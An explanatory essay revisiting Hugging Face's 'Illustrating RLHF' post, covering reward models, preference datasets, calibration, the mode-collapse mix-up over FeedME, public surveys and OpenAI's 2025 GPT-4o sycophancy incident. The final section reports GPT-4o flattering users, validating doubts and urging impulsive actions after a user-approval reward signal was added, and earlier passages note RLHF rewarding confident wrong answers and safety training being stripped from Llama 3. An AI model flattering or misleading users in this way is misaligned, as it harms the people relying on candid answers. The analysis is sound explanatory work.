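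In *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik and colleagues looked for the reason. Among reward models built from the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu family as the policy and trained on similar prompts, four scored from 60.0 to 68.7 on the new benchmark, yet the policies trained against them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.4. Reward models from other families, or trained on different prompts, did worse in PPO, even though they could do well on the benchmark and at best-of-N selection (generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one).

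A plausible explanation is that PPO keeps changing the policy's answers, and a reward model is more reliable on answers that resemble those it learned from. The evidence comes from fairly small models, so the question is only partly answered. But it suggests that a shared origin matters more than equal size, which was the post's focus. Casper and colleagues class the evaluation of reward models as tractable but expensive.

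### Is human preference data still scarce and inconsistent?

The post put the usual requirement at about 50,000 comparisons, more than academic laboratories could probably afford, and knew of only one large public dataset for general use, Anthropic's. By 2024 Ivison and colleagues could compare 14. They trained TÜLU 2 on each with DPO, starting from an average benchmark score of 56.8. A selection shows how little the number of comparisons mattered:

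| Dataset | Source of the judgements | Comparisons | Average score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2024) | Volunteers | 34,269 | 51.5 |
| StackExchange | Votes on a website | 500,000 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer | Human annotators | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| Nectar | AI | 180,099 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 60,908 | 61.0 |

HelpSteer did as well as Anthropic's dataset with a seventeenth of the comparisons. The Chatbot Arena data lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, apparently because the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. The best dataset was about the size the post described, but its judgements came from AI.

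AI feedback has therefore done a lot to solve the scarcity problem. It is also more consistent than human feedback. In the Interconnects interview, Lambert said that reward models predicted GPT-4's choices correctly 70 to 80% of the time, but people's choices only 60-something per cent of the time. Consistent judgements are easier to learn but aren't necessarily right. Some of AI feedback's advantage may also come from the tests, because two of the 11 benchmarks, AlpacaEval 1 and AlpacaEval 2, use GPT-4 models as judges. Lambert warned that a model can do better on such tests by imitating OpenAI's style.

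Human data has remained expensive. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the 2026 version of his book, Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 as small. The data usually arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer may have to discard much of the early material. A team can't simply reuse an old dataset, because comparisons work best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Lambert knew of no open model whose developers had released all their human preference data and their collection methods. Casper and colleagues consider the trade-off between cost and quality fundamental.

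Disagreement in human feedback is harder to fix with money. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% in the main RLHF papers. Some of the disagreement comes from haste or carelessness, which better working conditions and checks can reduce, but some exists because people want different things. Training a single reward model treats those differences as noise, so the majority's preferences prevail. Casper and colleagues class this problem as fundamental too, though they add that it is a limitation of AI alignment in general.

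Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Casper and colleagues describe an evaluator who always values action A at 1, but values action B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest, having overlooked its merits. B is worth 4 on average, but A wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula would then score A about 0.4 higher than B, and more comparisons of the same kind would only reinforce the mistake. The post's question has been partly answered on scarcity but remains open on disagreement.

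### Do models still state falsehoods without signalling doubt?

The post warned that models trained with RLHF could still give inaccurate answers "without any uncertainty". RLHF may make this worse. Casper and colleagues point out that confident answers can win higher ratings even when they are wrong, which rewards the model for sounding sure. They also cite OpenAI's finding that RLHF harmed GPT-4's calibration, meaning that the probabilities it assigned to its answers matched how often they were right less closely than before.

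RLVR doesn't automatically help. Under DAPO's rule, "I don't know" scores −1, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores −0.8 on average. Any guess that might be right therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Developers can change that by scoring an honest refusal above a wrong answer, so this part of the problem is tractable.

But that requires someone or something to recognise the wrong answer. Casper and colleagues say one of RLHF's fundamental problems is that human evaluators are easily misled. They describe a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. The post's warning still applies to questions that no program can check.

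## How did the post become a standard explainer, and what do people understand about RLHF?

"Illustrating RLHF" seems to have become a standard introduction because teachers and writers kept sending people to it. The clearest example is BlueDot's *Unit 3*, part of a course on AI alignment, which sets aside 2 hours and 20 minutes for four core resources on learning from human or AI feedback. The first describes how a coding error at OpenAI reversed the sign of the reward, which trained GPT-2 to write the most sexually explicit text it could. "Illustrating RLHF" is the second. The other two are Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI, which replaces some human judgements with those of a model following written principles, and the critique by Casper and colleagues. BlueDot's students get the mechanics from the post and most of the criticism from elsewhere.

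Wikipedia's article on RLHF was citing the post by March 2023. One of the sentences that cites it is about using Elo ratings to score outputs, which is the subject of the post's least clear passage.

Hugging Face also hosts a Chinese version, and the Chinese tutorial that misread the KL diagram cites the post as its reference. Brain Drip, a small course site, reproduces a diagram of the three steps and credits Hugging Face. These examples show who chose the post, but not how many people read it or what they understood from it.

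In his 2024 list of learning resources for Interconnects, Lambert described the post as "still a good introduction", though he warned that the list was biased towards his own work. He also noted that there were few resources for going deeper, apart from "often confusing research papers". That shortage probably helped the post become a standard explainer as much as its quality did.

### Other ways to picture RLHF

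Lambert also recommends a May 2023 guide by Chip Huyen, a writer on machine learning. The Hugging Face post treats SFT as optional, but Huyen presents it as a separate phase between pretraining and RLHF and explains what it adds. Given the words "How to make pizza", a pretrained model might continue with "for a family of six" or with another question, because both are plausible text. SFT teaches it to answer the question, and RLHF then teaches it which of many acceptable answers people prefer.

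Huyen also gives the correct formula for the reward model's loss, whereas the post makes a confusing remark about Elo at that point. The post is strongest on the final stage, because it shows how text from the policy passes through both the reward model and the frozen reference model.

Huyen illustrates the three phases with a drawing known as the shoggoth with a smiley face. A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. The monster's huge body represents the pretrained model, SFT gives it a more human face, and RLHF adds a small smiley mask. Cho (2023) opened a set of university course notes, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback (RLHF)*, with the same picture. Cho credited it to someone who posts as @anthrupad and described the training steps as "mutations" that bring the model closer to what its user intends.

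The drawing gets the proportions about right. Huyen puts pretraining at 98% of the computation and data for InstructGPT, and later training can be easy to undo. One paper on BlueDot's optional list is about removing the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 "in minutes". But the mask is misleading because it suggests a separate layer, while full fine-tuning changes the same parameters that pretraining set. The monster also suggests a hidden creature with its own intentions, which doesn't follow from the order of the training stages.

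Lambert's book, which appeared online in 2025 and in print in 2026, describes RLHF as one part of post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. The post had used RLHF to mean the whole process, starting with pretraining. The book also traces the method's roots in economics, philosophy and optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal.

The book's accompanying lectures show why this wider view is useful. *Lecture 1* shows how Tülu 3, an open post-trained model, responds to the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It replies with a full sentence about George W. Bush and adds the dates of his two terms. This kind of change is mostly one of format, and SFT can teach it. According to *Lecture 2*, SFT can work with as few as 1,000 to 10,000 good examples in a specialised field, and all post-training should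 begin by finding out how much SFT can achieve.

A newcomer who had read only the post might think that fixing a badly behaved model requires preference data and PPO, while the book's readers would first try training it on a few thousand good examples. Of the three, Huyen's guide probably best explains what each stage contributes, but the post is still the quickest way to see how the models in the last stage fit together.

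### What specialists misunderstood

Language model specialists had trouble with RLHF too. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) argued that the approach "remains poorly understood" and were most concerned about the reward model. Outsiders could attack a finished chatbot and publish what they found, but they usually couldn't do this with a reward model because companies rarely released one, even though a company might reuse it to train its next chatbot. Developers usually tested a reward model by checking how often it agreed with human comparisons held back from training. Beyond that, they judged it by how well the chatbot trained with it turned out.

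Lambert and his co-authors also set out what developers take for granted when they use a reward model:

- Choosing between two answers at a time is an adequate basis for modelling human values.
- A single model can represent many people by combining their preferences.
- It doesn't matter much that preferences change with time and context. (Judging many examples in a row might itself change them.)
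- The reward model's preferences come only from the comparisons, although it starts out as a language model with biases of its own.

The post discusses disagreement between annotators, which is relevant to the second point, but doesn't cover the last two. The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't measure how much harm any of these assumptions does. But it identified a gap in testing that RewardBench later began to fill.

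It also contains an ironic slip. The paper prints the reward model's loss as

log(1 + exp(r_chosen − r_rejected))

which has the two scores the wrong way round. Training on it would push the rejected answer's score above the chosen one's. The sentence below the formula describes the aim correctly, so this is almost certainly a typing error. But anyone who copied it into a program would be repeating the mistake that ruined GPT-2's manners.

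A more consequential mistake spread in 2022, that a well-known model had been trained with RLHF. On 8 November, a month before the Hugging Face post, the AI safety company Conjecture published *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by a researcher who writes as janus. The article was about text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI offered to developers. Mode collapse is the tendency to give the same few outputs when many others would be acceptable. For example, when janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model strongly favoured 97. In the article's original title, janus attributed the mode collapse to RLHF.

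OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with a method it called FeedME, not with RLHF. FeedME is supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that labellers rated 7 out of 7. It uses human feedback to choose training examples, but it has no reward model and no reinforcement learning.

In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus explained how the mistake had survived. Janus had talked for months to dozens of people about strange behaviour "due to RLHF", and nobody had objected. In the acknowledgements of *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus had thanked people at Anthropic and OpenAI for useful discussions, and later suspected that the silence of people who seemed well informed had come across as confirmation. The theory was also attractive because reinforcement learning does tend to make a model's outputs less varied. OpenAI had disclosed in a side note to its InstructGPT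 blog post that the models on sale used a "similar but slightly different training method", but janus found the note only while writing the correction.

People were still arguing about who was to blame in 2025. *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, posted that year on the same forum as the correction, accused the company of lying, or at least of being extremely misleading, for ten months of 2022. Someone replied that OpenAI had not explicitly lied, but that a reader who wasn't very careful could easily get the wrong idea and the company had done little to correct it. The side note supports the reply, at least if it was there from the start, because it shows that OpenAI disclosed the difference, though in a place where even specialists missed it.

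The correction did not rule out RLHF as a cause of mode collapse. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said the highly rated outputs came from "a mix of previously trained models". If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, supervised fine-tuning on their outputs could have reproduced the same behavior.

Researchers at Conjecture then tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with PPO. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that the fixation on 97 did not recur. The researchers also measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many options. Equal chances for all 101 integers would give 6.7 bits, while putting 90% on one number and dividing the rest equally would give 1.1 bits. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, the base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the fine-tuned ones.

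One commenter objected that this was the wrong thing to measure, because a model's wording can vary a lot even when all its stories end with a wedding party. The commenter had also found text-davinci-003 much worse than its predecessor at writing varied poems. Four prompts and one person's experience with poetry are not enough to settle the matter. The researchers' explanation, that the KL penalty keeps an RLHF model's outputs varied, is incomplete, because Anthropic's penalty was close to zero.

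Reading the post would not have prevented the original mistake. It describes InstructGPT as OpenAI's first popular RLHF model, which is true of the models in the research paper. But for most of 2022, the models developers used under the InstructGPT name were FeedME models, which were not trained with RLHF.

### What the public thinks a chatbot does

Surveys of the general public ask much more basic questions than these. They show what a typical chatbot user might believe, but they don't measure the post's influence because they don't separate its readers from everyone else.

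The most useful one is a poll of 2,301 American adults that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research carried out in August 2025. They weighted it to represent the country and gave a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog essay based on the full dataset, reports how people answered when asked what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt:

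| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| "Looking up the exact answer in a database" | 45% |
| "Guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned" | 28% |
| Following "a script of prewritten responses" | 21% |
| A human in the background writes each answer | 6% |

Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the next-word answer and 44% the database. Most people did know what chatbots do, as 86% correctly said that they write and answer questions with text. But only 51% knew that "hallucination" means making things up, while 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind. Non-users did slightly better than users on that question, by 52% to 49%. This gap is probably noise, though the essay calls it surprising. About 30% of the sample, or roughly 690 people, used chatbots at least sometimes, and the margin of error for a group that size is nearly 6 points.

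The essay argues that people who think a chatbot looks up its answers will trust it too much. That's plausible, but these questions don't test it. The database answer is less absurd than it was in 2022, because many chatbots can now search the web before replying. It is still wrong about where the wording comes from, and a chatbot can find the right page but misreport what the page says.

Another question was how AI systems learn to write. Of the respondents, 39% chose the correct answer, that they "read huge amounts of text from books, websites, and articles". A third believed that programmers had written down rules, and 23% that people had "typed in answers to millions of questions". The last group was partly right, because OpenAI's contractors did write answers for InstructGPT. But they wrote thousands rather than millions, and such answers are not the main source of a model's abilities.

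None of the answers to either question mentions people judging a model's output, so someone who knew only about pretraining could get both right. Next-word prediction explains how a chatbot can produce a fluent reply, but not why the reply is polite or agrees with the user. The poll therefore shows very little about public understanding of RLHF, except that most people lack the background needed to understand it.

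People seem to be partly aware of this. In an undated poll by Public First, only 32% of Americans were confident they could explain how modern AI models work. They also thought the models were best at maths and weakest at sounding sympathetic. Many people have a practical reason to know more. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults in which 49% said they used AI chatbots.

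### A model that learned to please

In spring 2025, ChatGPT's users saw that a model trained to be liked can learn to flatter. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on Thursday 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the new version "overly flattering or agreeable" and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

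OpenAI followed with a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It admitted that besides flattering users, the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI had changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, late on Sunday night. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

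OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It didn't publish how it weighted the signals.

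A simple example shows how a change in weights can have this effect. Suppose there are two possible replies to someone with a bad business plan, and two signals with invented scores:

| Reply | Main signal | User approval | Reward at 90:10 | Reward at 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Both signals still give each reply the same score as before. But once the main signal's weight falls below about 64%, the flattering reply gets more reward, so reinforcement learning makes flattery more common.

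OpenAI missed the problem before the launch for a related reason. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, but this was a poor test for sycophancy because the same sort of approval had helped to train it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call".

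"Illustrating RLHF" does not list annotators' shared liking for flattery among RLHF's limitations. The closest limitation it lists is disagreement between annotators, some of which is noise that more data can average out. A shared liking for flattery is a bias, and with more data from the same people, the model only learns it more reliably.

Evidence of this kind of bias was available by the end of 2022. OpenAI had noticed that its trainers preferred longer answers, and in December researchers at Anthropic reported that RLHF made models more likely to repeat a user's views back to them.

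The KL penalty, which the post describes as a safeguard against gibberish, does much less to prevent flattery. The reward model may correctly predict that people will like a compliment, and the penalty for one is small because it is ordinary English that the reference model might well have produced.
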